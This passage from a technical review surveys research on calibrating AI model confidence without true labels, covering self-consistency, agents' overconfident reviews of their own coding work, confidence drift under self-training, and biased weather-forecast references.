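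Across 36 combinations of models and question sets, this simple version lowered the average ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, compared with 0.051 for a correction based on true labels. The AUC stayed at about 0.65. A more elaborate version, which first trained a new confidence score on whether answers matched, raised the AUC to 0.71.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only that the stated confidence will match self-consistency as the number of questions grows. Zollo and colleagues split the possible error into two parts. For a given stated confidence,

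calibration error ≤ |average self-consistency − stated confidence| + |share correct − average self-consistency|.

More unlabelled questions shrink the first part, but measuring the second requires true answers. The paper's results show how large it can be. When the researchers measured self-consistency directly, using 100 further answers to each question, the ECE was 0.037 on maths but 0.144 on science and general-knowledge questions.

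A model's agreement with itself can overstate or understate its accuracy. If a model has learned a false date for a battle, it may give that date every time, so its self-consistency is 100% and its accuracy is zero. Agreement understates accuracy when a model's mistakes are scattered. If it is right 70% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice, two of its answers match only when both are right, which happens 49% of the time.

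Asking the model again gives it no new information about the battle. Turtel and colleagues make the related objection that a language model used as a judge can pass on its own biases when it has the same information as the forecaster. Repeatedly training a model on its own answers can make the problem worse (see the next section).

### Reviews that were no better than first guesses

A later estimate is a useful label only if whoever makes it has better information than before and uses it well. This may not be the case when an agent reviews its own work.

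In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems, and used tests to determine which attempts succeeded. For every attempt, separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the existing code. Others saw the attempt when it was a quarter, half or three quarters complete, and another reviewed the finished solution. None of these copies could run code.

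| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and the reviews did little to correct this. Gemini succeeded at 22% of the tasks, but its reviews put its average chance of success at 77%. Using the reviews as labels would have lowered Gemini's early estimates from 99% towards 77%, which is still 55 points too high. Claude's average estimate barely changed from start to end, so a check based only on revisions would have found almost nothing wrong, although both figures were more than double the actual success rate.

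The estimates made before the task also tended to be better at distinguishing successes from failures, even though the reviewers had strictly more information. This result is less certain, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes and the margins of error are wide. For GPT, the 95% interval for the AUC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the three pairwise differences is statistically significant, though all favor the estimates made before the task.

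Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the agent might not find the exact name of the setting. After seeing the solution, the reviewer found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the solution failed. If developers had scored the first estimate against the second, they would have taught the model to raise its estimate when it should have lowered it.

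Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its attempts to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. These drops brought the averages closer to the true success rates but didn't help much to identify the failures, because confidence fell by about the same amount in attempts that later succeeded as in those that failed.

Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate improved their reviews, lowering the expected calibration error (ECE) for all three, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT lowered its estimates by about 11 points for good and bad solutions alike, and ordinary recalibration based on true results did much better. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed solutions, as a useful review should, but with this sample the difference could be due to chance.

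Before the tasks, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Getting a second opinion from another company's model may therefore be no safer than relying on one model.

The study probably understates how useful later judgments can be. Its reviewers couldn't run the program, while an agent at work often can, and a test result would give it information it lacked at the start. Newer, stronger models may also differ in how overconfident they are. Still, seeing the finished work did not by itself make the later estimate a suitable label for the earlier one.

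### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's confidence before it starts to reason concerns all the answers it might give, while its confidence afterwards concerns only the answer it gave. Even a perfect review would therefore measure something different from the first estimate. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that training should treat the two as different quantities.

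Suppose a model would solve a problem in six of eight attempts. Its confidence before each attempt should be 75%. If it could judge its own work perfectly, its confidence afterwards would be 100% for the six correct answers and 0% for the other two. A drop from 75% to 0% on one attempt therefore doesn't mean either estimate was wrong. To check the first estimate, developers need to compare it with the average of the later judgments over many attempts.

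They can't do the reverse and score the later confidence against the average, because a model trained that way would learn to state 75% for correct and incorrect answers alike. Its confidence would then no longer help anyone find the mistakes.

Finlay and colleagues had a model state its confidence both before and after reasoning. They scored the first figure against the share of correct answers among several attempts, and the second against whether the answer it had reached was correct. In principle, scoring the first figure against single answers would teach the model the same thing, because single results average out to the same share. But a single result has eight times the variance of an average over eight. The reward also included a point for each correct answer, because otherwise the model could have earned a high calibration score by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

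On maths problems like those in training, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the new method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028, measured on its confidence after reasoning. The best of several methods with only one confidence estimate had an ECE of 0.059. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the gap almost disappeared, with 0.022 for the new method and 0.023 for the runner-up. But the runner-up had an AUC of only 0.51, compared with 0.80 for the new method, which means the runner-up had learned little more than the model's average success rate.

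The researchers also trained models with the two targets swapped. On the maths problems, the smaller model's ECE was slightly better with the swapped targets (0.024 instead of 0.028), although its AUC was lower. The larger model's ECE was much worse (0.087 instead of 0.022). On all three sets of questions unlike the training problems, both models had a lower ECE with the unswapped targets. Because the experiment swapped both targets at once, it can't show which one mattered, but the calculation above suggests that it was the target for the later confidence.

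The two estimates stayed close together. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points after a correct answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after an incorrect one.

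## How confidence drifts when a system learns from itself

A system can correct its early predictions with its later judgments only if those judgments stay as reliable as they were, and learning from itself can change how reliable they are. Confidence drift is a change in a system's confidence without a matching change in how often it is right. It can build up over rounds of training or within a single conversation. A similar problem arises when a model learns new things but its developers keep using a correction fitted to an older version.

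### Five rounds of training on its own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured the drift in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They had the model answer 3,000 trivia questions, then trained it on its own answers without checking whether they were right. They did this for five rounds, with each new version answering the same questions. Each version also took a test of 600 multiple-choice questions. They ran the experiment three times with different random seeds.

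The original model got 57.3% of the test questions right, with an average confidence of 96.3%. That left little room for its confidence to rise, so the researchers first corrected it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each option by a number, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. The researchers fitted the temperature on half of the test questions, applied it unchanged to the fifth-round model, and compared that model's confidence with its accuracy on the other half.

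After five rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, as had the AUC, from 0.711 to 0.704. But average confidence was now 4.9 percentage points higher than accuracy. Among the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A system that acts alone when it is confident and asks for help otherwise would act on these answers.

Without the initial correction, the drift would have been easy to miss. The model was already so overconfident that its uncorrected expected calibration error rose by only 0.015.

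### Why the model became more confident

Training a model on its own answers doesn't have to make it more confident. Suppose it gives "Paris" a 90% chance of being the answer to a question and "Lyon" 10%. If it draws "Paris" and trains on it, the raw score for "Paris" goes up in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it draws "Lyon", the score for "Paris" goes down in proportion to 0.9. Since it draws "Paris" nine times as often, the expected change is

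0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same holds for any set of answers y with probabilities p(y). The expected gradient, which is the average direction in which training pushes the model, is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual answers still move the model by chance, but not in any consistent direction. The result doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

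Sumit and colleagues' standard procedure violated the conditions for this argument in two ways. One was truncated sampling, a common setting under which the model chose each token (a word or part of a word) only from the most likely ones, which together had a probability of 95%. If a single token had a probability of at least 95%, the model always chose it. For example, if one token had a 96% chance and another had 4%, only the first would appear in the training data at that step, and every example would push its probability higher. The share of steps with such a dominant token rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, so the truncation had a growing effect.

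The other was that the researchers trained the model on each answer twice. The zero-gradient argument applies to a fresh sample from the current model, but by the second pass the model has changed. The extra pass fits the model more closely to the answer it happened to draw. In the extreme case, a model that was split 60–40 between two answers would become certain of whichever one it drew.

The researchers tested both explanations by tracking the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities. Under the standard procedure, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds, so the model kept an average of 79.5% of its entropy each round. It kept 85.6% without truncation and 94.4% with a single pass over each answer. Less training doesn't fully explain the effect of the single pass, because a model that trained twice on half of the answers kept only 88.1%.

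With both changes together, entropy stayed flat, as the argument predicts, though the researchers ran this version only once. The model's confidence on the multiple-choice test still ended up 7.3 points below its accuracy, so keeping entropy steady on the training answers didn't keep confidence steady on a different kind of question.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Other methods have the model answer a question many times and reward the answers that agree with the majority. In this case the expected push isn't zero. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate its size. If the majority answer has a probability of p, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best new probability is

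p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This adds 1/β to the log odds of the majority answer, whether or not it is right. With β = 1, a probability of 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. In practice, each training step makes only part of this change.

In the paper, training a model on self-assigned reward at first improved accuracy about as much as training on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The paper tested five kinds of self-assigned reward, and nearly all settings eventually failed. The most stable ones lasted about 1,000 training steps. In another experiment, the model was trained separately on each of 25 maths problems, with a reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

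The early improvement is real, however. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for low entropy improved its results on five sets of maths and science questions. This can work when a model's more confident answers are more often right. The paper warns that overconfidence could make the method "fail catastrophically".

Wrong majority answers do less harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because the pushes can partly cancel. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains that when majority votes can replace true answers depends on whether their errors have a component in common. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows why a common component is dangerous. Every problem pushes on a parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain value, while only one problem pushes on a parameter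 that affects that problem alone. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every problem. In a self-driving car, a general tendency to judge shapes as harmless could grow faster than a specific confusion, such as one between children and postboxes.

### Drift within a conversation

A model's confidence can also change without any training, because each new answer depends on what is already in the conversation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small Llama-based models answer exam questions, then criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. The models became increasingly overconfident and, as in the self-training experiment, their high-confidence answers became less accurate.

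They also tested when to apply a correction. The paper's abstract recommends recalibrating after every round, but the experiments favour recalibrating once, after the last round. For Llama 2, correcting only at the start, or after every round, led to a higher ECE than not correcting at all. This is probably because each revision shifts the model's confidence again, so an earlier correction no longer fits.

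Pressure from a user can have a larger effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B a question and then tried to talk it out of its answer in a second message. The ECE was 10 to 20 percentage points higher for the second answer than for the first. In 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers then used the correct answers to train a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state at each turn. The network kept the ECE below 10 points throughout but didn't change the model's answers.

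A model can become less confident as it builds on its own earlier answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) predicted that confidence would rise, and tested this with neutral follow-up questions, such as requests for more detail. Over five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points, and almost all of the drop came from open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change.

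The study used only 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended, so this is weak evidence about any of the three models. Its calibration figures are especially hard to interpret. The text describes Gemini's ECE as flat across the conversation, but the detailed results go from 0.33 to 0.20, 0.33, 0.07 and back to 0.33.

### Testing for predictable revisions

For an ideal reasoner, revisions average zero whatever the first estimate was. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test that needs no true answers. They collect many pairs of earlier and later estimates and fit a straight line:

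revision = M × earlier estimate + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, the average revision is 6 percentage points higher for a model that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%. A positive slope is a sign of entrenchment, the tendency to move further towards what one already believed.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about people's opinions, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a research paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim at each stage. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up over a long chain. Telling the models to think critically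 made little difference overall.

Entrenchment was correlated with worse forecasts across models and prompts, though something else might explain part of the correlation. The Brier score was slightly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, when the entrenchment score was near zero, and worse than 0.25 when the entrenchment score was about 0.04. The study didn't establish a link between entrenchment and accuracy for the research papers.

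The slope misses some kinds of drift. If every estimate rises by 5 points, the slope is zero and only the constant changes, so developers should check both. A positive slope doesn't show whether the first or the later estimate was wrong. Suppose a model first gives 40% to events that happen 20% of the time and 60% to events that happen 80% of the time. If reasoning moves its estimates to 20% and 80%, the slope is 2, although every revision was an improvement.

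Steady estimates can still be poorly calibrated. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. Its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers first showed the model five answers it had given independently. But on one set of commonsense questions, showing these answers raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.127 to 0.197, even though it made the probabilities steadier and the model's answers more accurate.

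Kim and colleagues also trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, without using true answers. When shown five independent answers, the trained model had an ECE of 0.067 on the same questions, compared with 0.107 for the original model asked in the usual way. The benefit was less reliable on the other two question sets. They conclude that consistency between early and later probabilities is necessary for sound reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration.

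### An old correction on a changed model

A correction can also become outdated when the model improves. Suppose the car's lookup table changes 30% to 42%, and a software update then fixes the model's error, so that 30% of the shapes it gives a 30% chance of being pedestrians really are pedestrians. If the developers keep the old table, it will add a 12-point error.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a method for estimating confidence, fitted to a model's early checkpoints, still works on later ones. Checkpoints are versions of a model saved at different points in its training.

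An overall score can make outdated confidence estimates look good, because questions that were easy for an early checkpoint usually stay easy for later ones. The researchers showed this by reusing an early checkpoint's confidence on each question for later checkpoints, without looking at the new answers. On trivia questions, the AUC was still about 0.83 to 0.85. When they included only questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong, the AUC was exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, because the right and wrong answers had the same confidence.

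Self-consistency adapts better because it uses the current model's answers. When tested with the model Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, self-consistency had an overall AUC of 0.886, almost the same as the 0.890 for a method trained on the later checkpoints. But on the questions where the model's knowledge had changed, self-consistency scored 0.760 and the other method 0.825.

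Training a confidence estimator on several early checkpoints instead of one sometimes helped. On the changed trivia questions, it raised the AUC for Marin 8B from 0.642 to 0.806, but for Olmo 3 7B the AUC stayed at about 0.75. A separate model used as a judge did well when it could answer the questions itself, but did worse when it judged larger models that could answer more questions than it could.

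### Why self-comparison misses shared drift

If drift raises the early and later judgments by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, so comparing them won't reveal it. The car can also appear to improve as it gets worse. Suppose that at 20 metres it gives 20% of the shapes a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian and the rest 0.1, and both figures are well calibrated. At 80 metres, the shapes look alike, and the car correctly estimates 0.26 for each. Now suppose that training on its own judgments pushes the close-up figures to 0.97 and 0.03, although the car is no better at recognising pedestrians. The average later judgment falls to 0.218, so the car learns to estimate 0.218 at 80 metres.

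The car's early estimates still match its later ones on average. If the developers estimate the Brier score by adding back the uncertainty that the car states at 20 metres, the score seems to improve from 0.192 to 0.170, but the true score has worsened from 0.192 to 0.194. To detect the problem, they need to compare the car's estimates with something that hasn't drifted too, such as an earlier version's estimates or the truth.

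### Restoring confidence and discrimination

After each round, Sumit and colleagues set the current model's temperature so that its average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original model. They needed true answers only to calibrate the original. With one exception, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of what they got by refitting the temperature on true answers every round.

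Under the standard procedure, this correction barely changed the ECE, which was about 0.09 with both the old and new temperatures. It helped more when the drift was larger. When the researchers replaced half of the model's answers in each round with correct reference answers, the model became badly underconfident, and the correction lowered the ECE from 0.192 to 0.074. In a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, it lowered the ECE from 0.247 to 0.057.

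Matching entropy assumes that the model should be as uncertain as it was at the start. That was reasonable here, because accuracy hardly changed. If accuracy had risen from 57% to 75%, the correction would have kept average confidence near 57% and made the model underconfident.

The researchers also compared several changes to the training itself. The table shows the results after five rounds, before any entropy matching. The original model's AUC was 0.711.

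| Training method | Confidence minus accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, truncated sampling | +4.9 points | 0.704 |
| One pass over each answer | −1.7 points | 0.727 |
| Ignoring tokens the model already predicts with over 90% confidence | −1.9 points | 0.714 |
| Bonus for high entropy | 0.0 points | 0.715 |
| Less weight on tokens the model already predicts confidently (focal loss) | −13.2 points | 0.742 |
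| Two answers per question, without truncation | −6.9 points | 0.742 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 points | 0.720 |

Training for a single pass, ignoring confident tokens, and adding an entropy bonus each kept overall confidence close to accuracy, but none of them improved the AUC significantly over standard training. The single pass helped somewhat with the most confident fifth of answers, where accuracy was 84.4% instead of 80.0%. The focal loss and using two answers per question improved discrimination but made the model underconfident.

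Combining two remedies, focal loss and entropy matching, gave the best result. The AUC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for standard training with entropy matching, and both methods had a similar ECE of about 0.09. The comparison covers one small model and three runs per method, so larger models may behave differently.

An intuitive remedy, training the model only on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, did poorly. The model's confidence ended up 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when the researchers trained it on a random half. They tested the confident half in just one run, but the result fits their explanation, since confident answers sharpen the model most.

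Developers can also keep frozen records of early predictions. If the car recalculated last year's estimates with this year's network, the early and later judgments could both have drifted. With the original figures stored, running the new network on the same images shows how much its estimates have changed. The evidence for this method is indirect and comes from entropy matching, which relies on a similar comparison with an old model. A record can show that estimates changed but not whether the change was justified, and the copied confidences in Wang and colleagues' experiment were useless where knowledge had changed. A frozen record alone therefore doesn't restore overall confidence or discrimination.

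An audit sample, a small set of cases independently checked against the truth, can show whether a change was justified if the sample is large enough. For a model that is right about 57% of the time, accuracy measured on 100 random cases will typically be off by 5 points, as much as the drift in the self-training experiment. With 400 cases, the typical error is 2.5 points. A sample of that size is enough to correct a large shift in overall confidence, but improving discrimination usually requires more labels and further training.

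True answers can also stabilise the training itself. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own majority answers, but replaced a limited number of these with true ones. Training still collapsed when they chose the questions at random, but stayed stable when they chose those where the true answer would change the training signal most.

Finding those questions requires knowing the answers, so the researchers trained small networks to predict which questions they were. With true answers to 20% of the questions, this method gave higher accuracy than majority voting alone and came much closer to the accuracy of training on true answers to every question. The researchers didn't measure calibration.

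Labels chosen this way are a poor basis for measuring drift. The method selects questions that the model probably got wrong, so the labels would make the model seem more overconfident than it is. Developers would still need a separate random audit sample to measure how far the model's confidence has drifted.

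## When the later judgment is itself biased

A system will learn the wrong estimates if its later judgments are wrong in a consistent direction, even when its confidence never drifts. Weather forecasters know this problem well because they routinely score their forecasts against a later judgment by the system that made them.

### Weather forecasts scored against their own analysis

A weather model starts each forecast from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. Forecasting centres produce the analysis by combining new observations with a short forecast from the same model, as Hu, Dance and colleagues (2023) explain in *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations*. A centre that forecasts Saturday's weather on Wednesday can later score that forecast against Saturday's analysis.

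The analysis draws on more information than the forecast, but the model's errors can affect both. If the model runs too warm over a stretch of ocean with few measurements, Saturday's forecast and Saturday's analysis will both be too warm there, and the forecast will get a good score. This matters most for forecasts of only a few hours. Hu and colleagues note that errors in these forecasts are unlikely to be independent of errors in the analysis, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

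A biased later judgment can make harmful data look useful. *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (2026) estimates whether individual observations improve or worsen a forecast, using a simulation in which the true weather is known. At one location, an observation that should have worsened the six-hour forecast appeared to improve it when the forecast was judged against the system's own analysis. Judging against the analysis and judging against the true weather still gave different results at 24 hours, but gave similar results at 96 hours.

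In other cases the problem is small. *Skill of Long-Range Forecasts of Ocean Wave Spectra* (2025) scores US Navy wave forecasts, including those for 3 and 17 days ahead, against both satellite measurements and the system's own analysis. The two sets of results largely agree, though the forecasts consistently correlate better with the analysis.

### A blurred reference

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, found a different bias in an analysis produced by machine learning. HealDA is a neural network that turns a day's observations into an analysis. They scored three forecasting systems against both HealDA's analyses and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Two of the systems used the same neural network for forecasting, but one started from HealDA's analysis and the other from ERA5. The third was ECMWF's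 own forecasting system.

Every system's humidity forecasts scored better against HealDA than against ERA5, by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours of lead time. A three-day forecast could therefore score as well against HealDA as a two-day forecast did against ERA5. Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour gain with a decade of traditional model development.

Every forecast ends up closer to HealDA's humidity maps because the maps are too smooth, leaving out small-scale variation that forecasts often get wrong. Shared mistakes can't be the main reason, because ECMWF's system doesn't use HealDA. For the pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, where HealDA's maps aren't too smooth, the scores stayed the same or got slightly worse. A system that used the humidity scores to set its error margins would make the margins too narrow for real weather.

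Scoring each system against its own reference can also change which one seems best. Forecasts started from HealDA were worse for most variables than those started from ERA5 when both were scored against ERA5. When the researchers scored each set against its own analysis, the HealDA forecasts looked up to 20% better for humidity and temperature at some heights. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it compares forecasts fairly only if they are all scored against the same reference. In the extreme case, a system that gives the long-term average as both its forecast and its analysis gets a perfect score.

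Gupta and colleagues recommend comparing systems against a common, fixed reference that doesn't come from machine learning, such as observations, an operational analysis or ERA5. They would use scores against a system's own analysis as a supplementary check. Even a common reference can favour some systems, since forecasts started from ERA5 have an advantage at short lead times when ERA5 is the reference.

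Forecasting centres have practical reasons to keep using their own analyses. An analysis covers the whole map evenly and is the centre's best estimate of the weather, while observations leave gaps and can contain larger errors. Another centre's analysis may be less accurate or use a different grid, and producing an independent one takes extra computing time. Gupta and colleagues also describe using a centre's own analysis as a possible World Meteorological Organization standard for physics-based models.

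In *Five guidelines for the evaluation of site-specific medium range probabilistic temperature forecasts*, Jewson and Ziehmann (2003) wrote that agencies used analyses mainly for convenience. They argued that only ground measurements can show whether a forecast for a particular site is useful. *Exploring the structure of time-correlated model errors* (2021), which concerns ECMWF's system, also recommends unbiased observations, such as those from weather balloons, for a thorough test.

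### Noise, constant bias and shared error

The effect of an error in the later judgment depends on whether the error is random, constant or shared with the early prediction. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Its predictions are right on average, and their errors have a variance of 1 square metre. The car compares each prediction with a later estimate of the pedestrian's position and uses the differences to correct its predictions and the variance it states.

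| Error in the later estimate | Predictions after correction | Stated variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right on average | 1 |
| Independent noise with a variance of 0.5 | Right on average | 1.5 |
| Always half a metre too far left | Half a metre too far left | 1 |
| Noise with a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.85 with the prediction's error | Right on average, but still wrong when the same thing misleads both | 0.3 |

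The last column follows from the formula

variance of the difference = variance of the prediction's error + variance of the later error − 2 × covariance of the two errors.

With independent noise, the covariance is zero and the result is 1.5, so the car's margins are wider than necessary. With shared errors, the covariance is about 0.6 and the result is 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the margins are little more than half as wide as they should be. Shared errors are more dangerous because they make the car overconfident.

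Independent noise can still lead developers to choose the wrong system. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, discuss this problem for the log score. For a normally distributed forecast with a stated variance of v, the penalty is

½ ln v + (squared error)/(2v),

leaving out a constant. Suppose one version of the car states the correct variance of 1 and another states 1.5. Against the true positions, their average penalties are 0.50 and 0.54, so the correct version wins. Against the noisy estimates, they are 0.75 and 0.70, and the wrong version wins.

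One correction Naveau and Bessac discuss subtracts the noise variance, here 0.5, from each squared error before scoring. This restores the right order on average. But developers need to know how noisy the later estimates are, and they can't work that out from the differences alone, as in the earlier example of a tracker and its sensor.

### Hazards that the later judgment misses

With yes-or-no labels, even random mistakes can cause bias. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 cases are true hazards, and the later judgment misses half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless cases. It then flags 1,000 hazards and 98 harmless cases, so the hazard rate appears to be about 1.1% when it is actually 2%.

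A system that learns from these labels will estimate the risk at 1.1%, which understates the true risk by almost half. If the system is meant to slow down when the risk exceeds 1.5%, it won't slow down in any of these cases. Its developers won't notice a problem if they check calibration against the same labels, because the stated risk and the apparent frequency agree.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how recalibration can make a model worse while appearing to improve it. They created an artificial data set in which ambiguous cases had a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another. They then trained and recalibrated a model on majority labels, which always gave these cases the more common label.

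Temperature scaling reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn with the true probabilities. Two other recalibration methods had almost the same error, which suggests that the labels, not the choice of method, caused the problem.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

If developers know how often the later judgment is wrong, they can correct the score for it. Liu and Chen (2018) call such a score a surrogate scoring rule in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. Let S₁ be the penalty for an early prediction if the case is a hazard, and S₀ the penalty if it isn't. Let e₁ be the share of hazards that the later judgment misses, and e₀ the share of harmless cases it flags. The corrected penalty for a flagged case is

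[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀),

and for an unflagged case it is

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

In the hazard example, e₁ is 0.5 and e₀ is 0.001, so the penalty is about 2.002S₁ − 1.002S₀ for a flagged case and 1.002S₀ − 0.002S₁ for an unflagged one. The later judgment flags half of the true hazards, so their average penalty is

0.5 × (2.002S₁ − 1.002S₀) + 0.5 × (1.002S₀ − 0.002S₁) = S₁.

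This is the penalty that would apply if the truth were known. The same calculation for harmless cases gives S₀. With the Brier score, the system now does best by stating 2%. The correction also gives the true share of hazards directly, as (1.098% − 0.1%)/0.499 = 2%.

The corrected scores make sense only as averages. If the system states 2%, the Brier penalty for a flagged case is 1.92, which is above the usual maximum of 1, and the penalty for an unflagged case is slightly below zero. The correction also makes the scores noisier. In this example, estimating the share of hazards equally well takes about 2.2 times as many later judgments as true outcomes. If e₁ and e₀ add to 1, the later judgment contains no information about the truth, and the formula divides by zero.

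For rare hazards, a small mistake about the false-alarm rate can cause a large error in the corrected estimate. If the later judgment wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless cases but the developers assume 0.1%, the estimate is 2.8% instead of 2%.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without knowing the truth, by comparing several people's reports on the same cases. Suppose 2% of cases are hazards, and three reviewers each miss half of the hazards and wrongly flag 0.1% of the other cases, with independent mistakes. Any two reviewers will both flag about 0.5% of the cases, and all three will flag about 0.25%. We can estimate the hazard rate from these shares. Adding the third reviewer halves the share, so each reviewer must catch about half of the hazards. Any two therefore both catch about a quarter of the hazards. That quarter is about 0.5% of all cases, so hazards are about 2%.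 The full method solves three equations, which also give the false-alarm rate. It requires knowing in advance only whether hazards are more or less than half of all cases.

### When both judgments share a blind spot

The correction assumes that, among true hazards, the chance of a miss doesn't depend on anything the early prediction was based on. Suppose half of the cases occur by day and half at night, and 2% of each are hazards. The later judgment catches every hazard by day and none at night. Overall it still misses half of the hazards, and the developers know this.

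If developers correct for missed hazards using the overall miss rate, the system will learn a risk of about 4% by day and 0% at night. The average is still 2%, but the system ignores every hazard at night. Separate error rates for day and night would reveal the problem but couldn't fix it, because labels from a judgment that misses every hazard at night can't show how many there are.

Real error rates can vary in a similar way. DetZero, for example, missed pedestrians with few lidar points far more often than other pedestrians, so a single miss rate would be wrong for both groups.

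Comparing several reviewers can make things worse if they miss the same hazards. Suppose three neural networks all catch the hazards by day and all miss those at night. Any two will both flag 1% of the cases, and so will all three. Because adding the third network doesn't reduce the share, the method will estimate that the networks catch every hazard and that only 1% of cases are hazards. The developers would then lower the estimate from 1.1% to 1.0%, further from the true 2%.

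### References with different errors

One remedy is to score predictions against a source whose errors have different causes. A car could compare its camera's early predictions with readings from a radar or a roadside camera. Gupta and colleagues tested HealDA this way. They started six-hour forecasts from its analysis and compared them with measurements that came in afterwards. Because the analysis hadn't used those measurements, errors in the analysis couldn't make the measurements agree with the forecast. The forecasts had slightly larger errors than forecasts started from ERA5.

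This remedy assumes that the reference's errors are unrelated to those of the early prediction, and that the reference is either right on average or has a bias that developers know. A reference can have a different name or developer and still share errors with the prediction. Gupta and colleagues point out that ERA5 and another ECMWF analysis use the same observations and have similar components, so the difference between them probably understates ERA5's true error.

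### A calibrated model as the reference

A less accurate but better calibrated model can also help correct a more accurate one. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, look for contradictions between the two. In their example, the main model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model always gives 50% and is calibrated, so the true rate of doubling must be 50%.

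The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. With the Brier score, this means adding 10 points to both figures, giving 20% and 80%. This lowers the score by 0.01, whatever the true frequencies in the two groups, as long as they average 50%. But the new figures aren't necessarily right, since the true frequencies could be 45% and 55%. The reference couldn't show this because it doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

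Kong and colleagues proved that an improvement can be guaranteed only if the two models can't both be calibrated. If the main model's estimates had been 30% and 70%, their average would have matched the reference, and the method would not have changed them.

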